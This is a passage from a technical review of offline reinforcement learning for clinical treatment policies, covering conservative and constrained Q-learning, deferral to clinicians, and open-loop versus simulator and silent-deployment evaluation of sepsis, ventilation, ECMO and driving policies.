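A case review can expose a recommendation based on only six patients, but the policy may contain many others like it. Researchers can limit the policy in advance so that it departs from usual care only where the records show how the alternative turned out, and they can have it leave some decisions to the clinician. Even a simple limit would rule out Policy A, which treats none of the thousand invented patients. Clinicians treated every severe patient, so the records don't show what happens when severe patients go untreated.

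### Penalties and filters

Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to ordinary Q-learning. The version that Nambiar and colleagues used for diabetes and sepsis minimises a loss that can be written as

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\sum_a \pi_b(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\right]+\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-y\right)^2\right]$$

Here $y$ is the usual Q-learning target. The first term in the brackets is close to the highest treatment value in the state when one value stands out, and the second is the average value of the treatments clinicians chose. If a rare treatment has an inflated value, it raises the first term a lot and the second hardly at all, so training pushes that value down. $\alpha$ controls how strongly training does this.

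A common version of batch-constrained Q-learning drops any treatment whose probability is below a set fraction of the probability of the clinicians' most common choice. With a cut-off of 30%, if clinicians choose their most common treatment 60% of the time, the policy can't use any treatment they choose less than 18% of the time. This filter doesn't account for how many records support each treatment, so it would keep one given to two of ten patients (20%) but drop one given to 100 of 10,000 (1%).

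Yousuf and colleagues applied a cruder filter to six ventilator settings. They divided the settings into ranges, which gave 26,880 possible combinations, and kept only the 1,870 that occur in the records. This removes combinations that clinicians always avoid, such as very small breaths with very little oxygen. But the filter doesn't depend on the patient's state, so a combination that one patient received becomes available for everyone.

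Implicit Q-learning never needs a value for an unrecorded treatment. It estimates the value $V(s)$ of each state by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w\left(Q(s,a)-V(s)\right)^2\right], \qquad w=\begin{cases}\tau & \text{if } Q(s,a)>V(s)\\ 1-\tau & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

over recorded actions only. Suppose 90% of patients in a state received a treatment with a value of 40, and 10% received one with a value of 80. With $\tau$ at 0.5, $V$ is the average, 44. With the 0.8 that Yousuf and colleagues used, it is about 52. The policy then copies clinicians' actions, giving each a weight of $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the better treatment's share rises from 10% to 45%.

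### A minimum number of records

*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum count. ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation) is life support in which a machine pumps blood through an artificial lung. The records covered 78 children, with an average of 80 hours each. Every hour, the policy could raise, lower or leave unchanged each of four controls, such as the machine's blood flow.

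They sorted the children's hourly states into 100 groups and counted how often clinicians took each action in each group. If $c(s,a)$ is that count and $m$ the minimum, the policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\pi_b(a\mid s) & \text{if } c(s,a)<m\\[2pt] \displaystyle\sum_{a':\,c(s,a')\ge m}\pi_b(a'\mid s) & \text{if } a \text{ has the highest } Q \text{ of the actions that meet } m\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

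Suppose that in a group of 40 hours, clinicians left the blood flow unchanged in 30, raised it in 7 and lowered it in 3. Lowering has the highest estimated value, followed by raising. An unrestricted policy would always lower the flow. With a minimum of 5 records per action, the policy lowers it 7.5% of the time, as clinicians did, and raises it the other 92.5%. With a minimum of 10, only leaving the flow unchanged has enough records, so the policy matches the clinicians' frequencies.

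Under that fallback, the policy still makes the decision. A clinician who lowers the flow in 3 hours out of 40 presumably has a reason in those hours, whereas the policy would pick the hours at random. Each record also covers only one hour, so five records could all come from one child.

| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted learning | -0.18 | 68% |
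| Minimum of 5 records | -3.04 | 20% |
| Minimum of 10 records | -3.56 | 11% |
| Minimum of 15 records | -3.56 | 9% |
| Imitation of clinicians | -4.32 | 6% |

Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues combine the two columns, value and disagreement, into a balance score, which is highest for the minimum of 5 (0.65, compared with 0.47 for unrestricted learning and 0.50 for imitation). Each column is rescaled between the worst and best results in the study, so adding one very bad policy could change every score. The score is also not adjusted for errors in the estimated values.

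The disagreement figures measure each control separately and then average the results. If disagreements on the four controls were independent, the unrestricted policy would match clinicians on all four in about 1% of hours, the policy with a minimum of 5 in 41%, and imitation in 78%. Clinicians leave the controls alone most of the time, so a policy that never changed them might also rarely disagree with clinicians, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

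### Benefit or extrapolation

The unrestricted policy may have the best estimated value because it would help the children most, or because its values come from settings that clinicians rarely tried. The estimates can't show which. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation, but they fitted it to records of the same children they had learned the policy from and took only the starting states from other children. A few lucky results could therefore inflate the estimate again.

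The study also evaluated each control separately, with the other three following the records. A policy that changes several at once could produce combinations that no child experienced. The study has no estimate for the clinicians' own care to compare with the rewards the children actually earned.

Yousuf and colleagues found the same ordering in ventilation, using records from 12,572 patients. To measure how close each policy stayed to the records, they fitted a model to the recorded combinations of patient state and ventilator settings, then averaged the log-probability it gave to the policy's choices. A higher average means the policy stayed closer to the records.

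| Policy | Estimated value | Closeness to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | -8.83 | not reported |
| Implicit Q-learning | -6.90 | -0.38 |
| Conservative Q-learning | -5.42 | -28.53 |
| Several value networks | -3.02 | -38.13 |

The last method trains several networks and lowers a value when they disagree about it. It had the best estimate, but its choices were the furthest from the records. Converted from the logarithmic scale, its typical choices were more than $10^{16}$ times less probable than those of implicit Q-learning under the model of the records. A plot of how often it chose each breath volume would not have shown this, because it chose each volume roughly as often as the clinicians did, but for different patients or together with different settings.

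Most of the apparent distance for conservative Q-learning may come from how its choices were converted into exact settings. The policy chose ranges, and the researchers replaced each range with the most common value in it. When they put implicit Q-learning's settings through the same conversion, its closeness score fell from -0.38 to -35.99.

The same experiment gives direct evidence of extrapolation. When Yousuf and colleagues converted the ranges in other ways, such as drawing a random value from each, fitted Q-evaluation either greatly overestimated the policies' values or did not converge. They warn that this method can overestimate when a policy moves far from the records, and they think clinicians are most likely to accept implicit Q-learning. To choose among versions of each policy, they kept the 10% closest to the records, then picked the one with the highest estimated value.

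Policies that depart further from the records do not always get higher estimates. In the diabetes data of Nambiar and colleagues, a double deep Q-network agreed with clinicians in only 1.5% of visits and scored -3.1 by weighted importance sampling, while every version of conservative Q-learning they tried scored between 3.5 and 5.7. But importance sampling is less reliable when a policy almost never matches the recorded treatment.

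Training a policy with a conservative method also doesn't ensure that its value is estimated conservatively. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* trained a steroid policy with conservative Q-learning and reports an estimated value of 1.94, compared with 1.84 for clinicians. The reward was +1 for survival and -1 for death, and 38.6% of patients died, so the average reward was 0.23. The study also tested small daily rewards for improvement, worth at most 0.15 a day for up to seven days. Even if every patient had earned all of them, the clinicians' average would have been at most about 1.28. Unfamiliar treatments can't be the only cause of this error, because the estimate for the care patients actually received is also too high.

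Researchers can break down a policy's estimated advantage by how many patients received the recommended treatment, to separate benefit from extrapolation. If the advantage comes mainly from recommendations based on fewer than 30 patients, the records provide little evidence for it. If the advantage remains when the policy follows clinicians in all those cases, extrapolation is a less likely explanation, though confounding is still possible.

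### Choosing among the commonest treatments

Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, start from what clinicians do and change it as little as possible. They fit a decision tree that groups patients by the treatments clinicians tend to give them. The simplest policy always gives the commonest treatment in the patient's group. A looser one chooses among the $k$ commonest, in the same proportions as clinicians:

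$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_b(a\mid s)}{Z_k}$$

where $Z_k$ is the share of decisions that the $k$ commonest treatments account for. This keeps the importance weights under control, because each matching decision multiplies a patient's weight by only $1/Z_k$. If the three commonest treatments cover 80% of decisions, the largest weight after six steps is about 3.8.

The policies were tested on sepsis records from MIMIC-III, covering up to 24 hours per patient, with a reward of +100 for survival and -100 for death. The table shows averages over 50 random splits of the data.

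| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Commonest treatment | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three commonest treatments | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best average outcome among the three commonest | 85.3 | 7 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 83.0 | 19 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 67.3 | 6.5 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Random treatment has the highest estimate, which would mean that only about 1% of patients die. Such a figure can arise because the effective sample size is only 1.6. Conservative and batch-constrained Q-learning had effective sample sizes only slightly larger, although both methods are designed to stay close to the decisions in the records.

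Allowing three treatments instead of one raised the effective sample size about tenfold. When the policy used outcomes to choose among those three, the effective sample size fell to 7. In rheumatoid arthritis, the policy based on the most common treatment had an effective sample size of 406, compared with 3 to 7 for the reinforcement learning policies.

The estimates for the common treatments are more precise, but they may still be biased. A value of 75.1 corresponds to a mortality of about 12%, compared with 14% under clinicians. The difference may arise because the majority makes better decisions than individual clinicians who depart from it, or because clinicians reserve unusual treatments for patients who worry them in ways the records don't capture. In the second case, dropping those treatments would also drop the patients most likely to die, and the policy would look better without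 helping anyone. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors may remain.

### Leaving decisions to the clinician

A policy can also make no recommendation. Lee, Tang and colleagues studied loop diuretics, drugs that make the kidneys remove salt and water, in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. Doctors often give these drugs to patients who are breathless because of fluid in the lungs. The study used data from 36,570 hospital stays in Michigan. The policy's options each day were to give a diuretic or not, and the reward depended on whether the patient left hospital alive.

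This problem has two actions and 60 states, and its 120 combinations are much easier to support with data than the 18,750 in the sepsis studies. Each state appeared on an average of about 3,800 days in the data used for learning. The researchers also used batch-constrained Q-learning and a method that discourages uncertain choices.

They then marked a state as unimportant if neither action made much difference to the estimated outcome, and left those decisions to clinicians. They marked 36 of the 60 states this way. In 22 others, the policy recommended what most clinicians did. It differed from the majority in only 2, where it always recommended the diuretic and clinicians gave it about a third of the time.

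Among the 6,805 stays from 2019 set aside for testing, estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction ran from -0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, so it just included zero. Among the 2,152 stays that included one of the two divergent states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with an interval of 0.4 to 2.8 points. These reductions amount to about 35 and 34 deaths respectively, so nearly all the estimated benefit comes from stays that included those two states. Clinicians therefore have a small, specific question to investigate.

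The evaluation had an effective sample size of 3,168 for all the test stays and 550 for the smaller group. Without deferral, no policy reached the researchers' minimum effective sample size, which was 10% of the patients used to choose among the policies. When a policy defers to clinicians, that decision contributes a ratio of 1 to the importance weight, so stays that the evaluation would otherwise have discarded can count.

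Those figures make the estimate more precise but can't rule out confounding. Patients in the two states were slightly older than average and had mild kidney impairment, which Lee and colleagues suggest may have made clinicians hesitate. They also had higher levels of a blood marker of fluid overload. If clinicians withheld the drug mainly from patients who looked too frail for it, those who received it would have been more likely to survive even without it.

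Hidden severity can also make a state look unimportant. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points, but doctors give it to patients whose risk was 5 points higher to begin with. Recorded mortality is then the same with and without the drug, so the policy defers even though the choice matters. Deferring when estimated differences are small also doesn't guard against thin data. A policy can estimate a large difference between two treatments in a state where almost nobody received one of them, and it will make a recommendation unless it also checks how often the records include each treatment in that state.

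### When the reward hardly matters

A restricted policy can agree with clinicians even if its reward is completely wrong. Suppose clinicians treat 90% of patients in a severe state, and that half the treated patients die, compared with 90% of the untreated. If survival earns +1 and death earns -1, the average reward is 0 with treatment and -0.8 without it. If a programming error reverses the signs, so that each death earns +1, the average reward without treatment becomes +0.8, and an unrestricted learner would withhold treatment from everyone.

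For a single decision between two treatments, minimising the loss of conservative Q-learning favours the rarer one only if its average reward is higher by more than

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{1}{b_{\text{rare}}}-\frac{1}{b_{\text{common}}}\right)$$

where the two $b$'s are the shares of patients who received each treatment. With $\alpha$ at 1 and shares of 10% and 90%, the rarer treatment needs an advantage of 4.4. The largest possible difference between two average rewards on this scale is 2. The policy therefore recommends treatment under the correct reward, the reversed one, and a reward of zero for everybody. Its agreement with clinicians in this state is 90% in all three cases.

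When every reward is zero, the learner has only the clinicians' choices to learn from. The bracketed expression in the loss is the same one used to train a model to predict those choices, so the method becomes close to behaviour cloning.

This behaviour depends on how strong the penalty is relative to the rewards and on how far clinicians agree. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the rarer treatment needs an advantage of only 0.44, and the reversed reward leads the policy to withhold treatment. If survival and death score +100 and -100, even an $\alpha$ of 1 has almost no effect. Where clinicians treat 60% of patients instead of 90%, the required advantage at an $\alpha$ of 1 is 0.42, so the reversed reward would change the recommendation. A faulty reward would therefore do harm where clinicians are divided, and overall agreement could stay high because most decisions are uncontroversial.

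This insensitivity can protect patients, because a strongly restricted policy will still give most of them their usual care if the recorded rewards contain errors. But the care is then acceptable because the clinicians' practice was acceptable, and high agreement doesn't show that the policy learned anything from what happened to patients. Matsson and colleagues' common-treatment policies use no reward, yet their estimated values were higher than the clinicians'.

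The diabetes study shows that a policy can often agree with clinicians without learning much. At each visit, Nambiar and colleagues' policy chose among 13 options, such as raising a dose or adding a drug. With the standard penalty, it matched clinicians in 62.5% of visits. Clinicians' most common choice was to make no change, which they did in 64.0% of visits, so a policy that never changed anything would have matched them slightly more often.

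A simple way to test whether the reward affects a policy's recommendations is to retrain the policy with every reward set to zero, and again with the original signs reversed. If the recommendations stay the same, the policy offers little beyond a model that copies clinicians. If they change in some states, the reward matters there, and clinicians should review it for those states. Policies trained on different plausible rewards may also agree only because the same penalty keeps them all near usual care, which limits what comparing them can show.

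### What restriction leaves in place

Restriction also preserves mistakes that clinicians share. In the diabetes records, doctors made no change in 51.2% of visits where the patient's long-term blood sugar was above target. Nambiar and colleagues suggest that this may reflect short consultations or lack of expertise. Some patients may have had good reasons to stay on the same treatment, but probably not all of them. Doctors intensified treatment in 40.3% of the above-target visits, and conservative Q-learning recommended doing so slightly less often, in 37.8%.

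A weaker penalty raised the figure to 57.5%. The researchers also resampled the records so that each option appeared equally often, which raised it to 76.1%. But the rarest option accounts for 0.01% of visits, or about 80 in the training data. Resampling made it appear nearly 800 times as often without adding any patients. The penalty then treats this option as well-supported, so it no longer protects the policy where the data are thinnest.

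None of these limits removes confounding. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with identical records, treatment and no treatment have 500 patients each, so both pass every filter and minimum count. A restricted policy would still learn to withhold a drug that reduces mortality. The steroid policy trained with conservative Q-learning treated fewer patients than clinicians on the first day, 55% compared with 63% in MIMIC-IV and 22% compared with 47% in a second database. That could be better care, but hidden severity would also lead the policy to treat fewer patients.

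Counting records also doesn't show how researchers selected them. In the heart-lung study, Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues kept only the first 48 hours of records for children whose neurological injury scores stayed normal, but kept everything up to the last assessment for children whose injury persisted or got worse. Settings that clinicians used mainly late in treatment therefore appear mostly in the records of injured children, and can look harmful even if many records include them.

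Severely ill patients may get the least from a restricted policy. Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, studied when to turn down a pump that supports a failing heart, using records from 379 patients. Few of the records show unstable patients on a low pump level, presumably because clinicians avoid that combination. The researchers subtract a penalty from the reward when similar records are scarce:

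$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\left[\tau-\ln p(s,a)\right]$$

Here $p(s,a)$ measures how densely the records cover that state and pump level, and $\tau$ is a density threshold (unrelated to the $\tau$ in implicit Q-learning). Above the threshold, the penalty becomes a bonus, so the policy earns extra reward for common decisions. This discourages dangerous experiments with unstable patients, but it doesn't provide the evidence a clinician would need to decide whether such a patient could manage with less support.

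Overall figures can hide this gap, so researchers should report how often a policy defers at each level of severity. They should also count a policy as deferring when it falls back on the clinicians' average frequencies.

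## Running the policy in simulators and prospective tests

Even a restricted policy has usually been tested only on records of patients whom clinicians treated. In most of the checks so far, the policy recommends a dose, but the patient's next state reflects the dose the clinician gave. Engineers call this open-loop testing. In closed-loop testing, the policy's own action determines what happens next, either in a simulator or in the real world.

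Suppose clinicians give a patient 500 ml of fluid in each of six four-hour blocks, and the policy would give 450 ml. When the policy is evaluated on the records, each dose it recommends is 50 ml short, but the patient has received the full dose in every earlier block. If the policy treated the patient and kept giving 450 ml, the shortfall would reach 300 ml within a day. That might harm the patient, or the policy might respond to a lower blood pressure with a larger dose and make up the difference. The records can't be used to tell which would happen, because the patient in them received the full doses.

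A standard identity makes the difference precise. For a policy π and the clinicians' policy $\pi_b$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_b)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\left(Q^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)-V^{\pi_b}(s_t)\right)\right]$$

The term in round brackets is the gain from taking the policy's action once and then returning to the clinicians' care. The average is over the states that patients reach under π, whereas agreement is averaged over the states that patients reached under clinicians.

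### Steering errors and crashes

Researchers in automated driving can score a system on recorded data and also let it drive in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 neural networks to copy the steering of an automated expert in a simulated town. Their basic offline score was the average squared difference between the network's steering angle and the expert's. They then let the networks steer on 25 trips per evaluation, among other cars and pedestrians, and recorded the share of trips completed.

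In a new town with new weather, the correlation between steering error and completed trips was only 0.39 in absolute value (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship) among the better half of the networks by offline score. Two networks had similar average errors, yet one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. Both often strayed from the expert's steering, but the one that crashed also made a large, brief error in a turn, which hardly affected its average.

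The study tested four networks that differed only in regularisation, the measures that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. The results show how unreliable the offline ranking can be.

| Regularisation | Error, training town | Trips completed, training town | Error, new town | Trips completed, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0014 | 92% | 0.0092 | 8% |
| Mild dropout | 0.0010 | 84% | 0.0074 | 20% |
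| High dropout | 0.0007 | 76% | 0.0166 | 4% |
| High dropout and altered images | 0.0013 | 88% | 0.0051 | 36% |

In the new town, the offline error ranks the four networks correctly. In the training town it ranks them in reverse order, so a researcher who chose by lowest error would have picked the worst driver. The best and worst networks there differ by only four trips out of 25, so chance may explain the reversal.

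The correlation rose to 0.54 when Codevilla and colleagues improved the test data by disturbing the expert's steering, so that the recordings included recoveries from mistakes. Adding images from cameras pointed 30 degrees to each side raised it to 0.77. Those images resemble what a network would see after steering off course. Hospital records have no equivalent, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have been after a different dose.

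Counting how often the steering was wrong by more than a set fraction of the expert's angle also helped, giving a correlation of 0.64. Across 12 comparisons like those in the table, the best driver scored best on this measure 10 times and on squared error 6 times.

### Driving scores up to 2026

Later work confirmed the problem and found a partial remedy. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation in 2023 between driving quality and the distance between planned and recorded paths. In a planning competition that year, the winner of the open-loop ranking did poorly in closed-loop tests. The paper also describes a simple network that matched the best open-loop results on a widely used dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road. The network resembles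 a treatment policy that scores well by recommending no change.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, replaced the simple towns of 2018 with 36 longer routes, averaging about 1.5 km, and found an even weaker relationship between offline and online results. One reason they give is that recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, so average error is a poor measure of performance in emergencies. Another is that equal errors to the left and right get the same score, even if there is a car on the left.

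Their remedy gives more weight to errors where the network is uncertain, which they measure by running it several times with random parts switched off and seeing how much the outputs vary. This improved the correlation by over 13% compared with earlier offline measures, and the improvement was larger when they tested a small remote-controlled car on real pavements. Weighting by uncertainty has the same purpose as reporting disagreement by severity, but a network can also be wrong when its uncertainty is low.

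Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared published results for driving systems tested on both recorded scenes and a simulator. The simulator's driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction. For seven systems, they report a rank correlation of -0.36 between path error and driving score (p = 0.43), although the seven pairs in their table give about -0.14. Seven systems are too few for either figure to establish much.

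The result was better for an offline score that measures likely consequences. The NAVSIM benchmark takes a recorded scene, lets the system plan the next four seconds and calculates

$$\text{score}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+2\,C+5\,EP}{12}$$

$NC$ penalises collisions the car causes, and $DAC$ penalises leaving the drivable area. Either can reduce the score to zero. $TTC$ measures the margin before a collision, $C$ measures comfort, and $EP$ measures progress along the route. Across eight systems, the rank correlation between this score and the simulator's driving score was 0.90 (p = 0.002).

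The ranking still had errors. The SafeDrive system had the best collision score of the eight and came third overall on recorded scenes, but fifth in the simulator. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, since the simulator penalises slow driving. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the version of the simulator test behind these scores reports slow driving separately. SafeDrive also made more progress in NAVSIM than two systems that beat it in the simulator.

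NAVSIM can estimate consequences because a car's path over four seconds follows from its speed and steering, and the recording shows where the other cars went. A sepsis policy cannot be tested this way, because calculating what a different dose would have done to a patient requires the knowledge that the policy is supposed to learn.

### EpiCare's invented diseases

A medical simulator can get around this if its diseases are invented, because the researchers then know the true effect of every treatment. Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick built one, *EpiCare* (2024), to test learning methods and off-policy evaluation. In its default version, a simulated patient is in one of 16 disease states. The policy cannot observe the state and receives only eight symptom scores, which overlap between states and also depend on the treatment. It chooses among 16 treatments up to eight times.

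Every disease state has at least one effective treatment, which brings remission with a probability of 80% to 100%. Other treatments may move the patient to another disease state, and a symptom that becomes extreme ends the episode with an adverse event. Remission adds 100 points, an adverse event subtracts 100, and symptoms and treatments subtract smaller amounts along the way. The researchers generated eight such diseases at random.

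For each disease, they simulated a trial with 131,072 patients. The trial randomised treatment again at every decision, favouring treatments with better average results. They trained seven kinds of policy on these records, four times each, and ran every policy on 1,000 new patients. For comparison, they wrote a standard-of-care policy to represent a competent clinician. It uses the average benefit of each treatment and avoids treatments that would worsen an already severe symptom, but it can't identify the hidden state.

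Four methods beat the standard of care. Conservative Q-learning did best, and it, implicit Q-learning and a deep Q-network also caused fewer adverse events. But no method beat the standard of care with fewer than 2,048 patients, which is close to the 2,876 in the largest real trial of this kind. With fewer than 256 patients, the deep Q-network did worse than random treatment.

Hargrave and colleagues then computed five off-policy estimates from another 131,072 simulated patients and compared them with the true results. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) across the eight diseases, and the true score for the first disease. AWAC, which favours recorded actions with good results, often chose the recorded action, as behaviour cloning did. The direct method predicts returns with a regression.

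| Policy | True score, first disease | Importance sampling | Weighted | Per-decision | Weighted per-decision | Direct method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 12.3 |
| AWAC | 30.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 11.8 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 76.5 | 37.1 | 35.0 | 38.3 | 30.7 | 46.9 |
| Deep Q-network | 77.0 | 35.4 | 10.9 | 57.9 | 44.4 | 93.5 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 79.4 | 37.7 | 10.7 | 56.0 | 46.9 | 106.4 |

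The estimates were accurate for the two worst policies in the table, which stayed close to the trial's choices. For the three good policies, most errors exceeded 30 points on a scale with a maximum of 100. Weighted importance sampling was much more accurate for two of them, but an error of about 11 points is still larger than the 2.4-point difference between their true scores.

The simulated trial was large, but few of its patients received the whole course of treatment that a new policy would choose. If the trial had assigned the 16 treatments equally often, only about 32 of its 131,072 patients, or one in 4,096, would have received a given course of three treatments. In hospital records, doctors' unrecorded impressions can also influence who receives which treatment and bias the estimates. The simulated trial avoided this bias by assigning treatments at random.

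For the first disease only, the researchers also retrained the policies on records from the standard-of-care policy, which is closer to learning from hospital records.

| Policy | Trained on the randomised trial | Trained on standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24.4 | 41.5 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 76.5 | 42.6 |
| Deep Q-network | 77.0 | -59.6 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 79.4 | 54.3 |

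Copying improved because the care it copied was better. The other policies got worse because standard care includes fewer alternative treatments, and the deep Q-network, which has no safeguard against overrating treatments, scored far below zero. Conservative Q-learning still beat the standard of care, so a learner can sometimes improve on usual practice from records of that practice alone. But it had plenty of data, from 131,072 patients with one disease who were all treated by the same rule.

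Hargrave and colleagues expect real medicine to be harder than EpiCare, so they treat these results as an upper limit on what to expect in practice. That is a judgement, since other simulator settings could give more accurate estimates. EpiCare can show that an estimator is unreliable under known conditions, but not whether a particular sepsis policy is safe, because it doesn't simulate sepsis.

### Simulators made from hospital records

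*ICU-Sepsis*, by contrast, takes its 716 states, 25 treatments and transition probabilities from the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, and its design is close to the AI Clinician's. For each state, the simulator keeps only the treatments that were given more than 20 times. If a policy chooses another treatment, the simulated patient responds as if one of the kept treatments, picked at random, had been given.

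This makes dangerous choices look harmless. In the simulator, a policy that picks treatments at random has a 78% survival rate, the same as the clinicians' policy. The paper explains that the simulator can represent only reasonable treatments, because clinicians rarely made poor decisions and the cut-off removed the rare ones.

For the thousand invented patients, a simulator built with the same rule would assign untreated severe patients the outcomes of treated ones. Policy A, which treats nobody, would have 95 simulated deaths instead of 135, and every other policy would also have 95.

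The best policy in the *ICU-Sepsis* simulator reaches a survival rate of 88%, but it was computed from the same transition probabilities used to evaluate it. Simulated stays are also shorter than those in the data, averaging 9.2 steps under the clinicians' policy compared with 13.3. The paper offers the simulator as a benchmark for algorithms and warns against using it to draw conclusions about treatment.

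*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate simulator to each patient instead of sorting patients into shared states. Each simulator tracks six physiological variables and three treatments in continuous time. It combines a simple equation for the body's response with a neural network that corrects the equation to fit the patient's record. A policy can therefore choose a dose the patient never received, and the simulator computes a response.

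For the offline tests, the researchers first trained a policy for each patient in that patient's simulator. They used these policies to generate records, and trained a deep Q-network and a guarded version of conservative Q-learning on the records. They ran the learned policies in the simulators of ten test patients. *Individual* policies learned from records generated for the test patient, while *population* policies learned from records generated for other patients.

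| Policy | SOFA score at 96 hours | Time with lactate below 4 mmol/L |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that generated the records | 5.16 | 100% |
| Deep Q-network, individual | 7.81 | 84% |
| Deep Q-network, population | 9.34 | 79% |
| Guarded conservative Q-learning, individual | 5.82 | 99.9% |
| Guarded conservative Q-learning, population | 7.06 | 90% |

None of the offline learners matched the policy that produced their data. The population rows are more realistic, because a new patient has no complete record to build a simulator from.

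Time at high lactate was also unevenly distributed across patients, which the averages don't show. Under the population deep Q-network, ten patients spent a mean of 79% of their time at safe lactate levels, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, nearly the largest possible for that mean. This could happen if two patients spent almost all their time above the limit and the other eight spent almost none. Someone judging the policy would want to examine such patients first.

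In a second test, on synthetic records of patients with low blood pressure, the safety measure did not detect pressure that was too high. The clinical target was a mean arterial pressure of 65 to 80 mmHg, but the measure counted any time at 65 or above as safe. Under one guarded policy, trained on groups of similar patients, the average final pressure was 82 mmHg with a standard deviation of 28, so the measure must have counted some patients as safe when their pressure was well above the target.

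For one test patient, the individual simulator reproduced the record much better than the population simulator, with a normalised squared error of 0.31 compared with 0.85. But the individual simulator had been fitted to that same record, and even a perfect fit would test it only on the doses the patient received.

Every simulator built from such records has to fill this gap with an assumption. *ICU-Sepsis* uses the average of common treatments, and *MedGym* uses an equation and a neural network. Simulators also reproduce the bias that unrecorded causes introduce into the records. A simulator fitted to the earlier example of 1,000 patients with identical records would make a life-saving drug look harmful, so a policy that withheld the drug would also score better when run in the simulator. Such a simulator is therefore much more useful for identifying policies to investigate than for showing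 that a policy works.

### Running silently beside clinicians

Zhao recommends moving, as the risk permits, from replay and simulation to validation elsewhere, then silent deployment, limited decision support and finally a controlled evaluation. In silent deployment, the policy receives live data and the hospital stores the policy's recommendations without showing them to clinicians.

A silent run can expose problems that don't appear in a tidy research database. For example, a laboratory result may reach the computer hours after the blood sample was taken, or the record may show an order for a drug that the patient never received. A silent run also shows what the policy would recommend for current patients under current practice. Like an open-loop driving test, it can't show what would happen if anyone followed the advice, because clinicians still choose the treatment.

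For a state that affects one patient in 1,000, the chance of meeting at least one case among $n$ patients is

$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

After 1,000 patients the chance is only 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. One case is too little to judge the policy by, so the table also gives the numbers needed for 10 and 30 cases. The third column gives the upper 95% confidence limit on how often the policy could give dangerous advice in this state if the run reveals none. The last column assumes 1,500 sepsis patients a year, roughly what the AI Clinician's training hospital supplied.

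| Cases wanted | Patients needed for a 95% chance | Rate of dangerous advice not ruled out | Years at one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 95% | 2 |
| 10 | 15,700 | 26% | 10 |
| 30 | 39,500 | 9.5% | 26 |

If the state instead occurs once in 1,000 decisions, and patients have 13 decisions each, about 230 patients would be enough for one case, provided decisions were independent. The real number would be higher because a patient who enters a severe state often stays in it.

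Researchers can find rare states faster in old records than in a silent run. The AI Clinician's 79,073 test admissions would include about 79 cases of a condition that affects one in 1,000, and researchers could examine the policy's advice for all of them without waiting for new patients. A silent run is more useful for checking that the live system sends the policy the same information as the records.

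### Advice that clinicians may reject

Once clinicians see the recommendations, treatment depends on both the policy and the clinician. Zhao points out that clinicians may accept, change, delay or ignore advice, and wants studies to record how the system presents its advice, how long clinicians take to respond and how they override it. The same policy could help patients in one unit and harm them in another if doctors there are too busy to question its advice.

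If experienced doctors keep rejecting the same recommendation, either the policy fails to account for something about those patients or the doctors share a habit worth examining. In rare severe states, though, doctors may reject most of the policy's unusual recommendations. If a state affects one patient in 1,000 and doctors follow such a recommendation 20% of the time, one patient in 5,000 will receive the treatment. It would take 50,000 patients to produce ten such cases on average.

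Those ten would not be typical either. A doctor might accept advice to give a low dose of vasopressor to a patient who looks better than expected from the numbers, and reject it for one who looks worse. Comparing deaths after accepted and rejected advice would repeat the mistake of comparing patients whose care matched a policy with those whose care did not.

Advice can do harm even when clinicians are free to reject it. Zhao warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestions too readily, and of alert fatigue, when clinicians stop paying attention because a system interrupts them too often. The advice can also change the records that the next version of the policy learns from. If doctors accept a mistaken dose often enough, it will no longer be rare in the data, and a minimum count will stop excluding it.

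### What a randomised trial can detect

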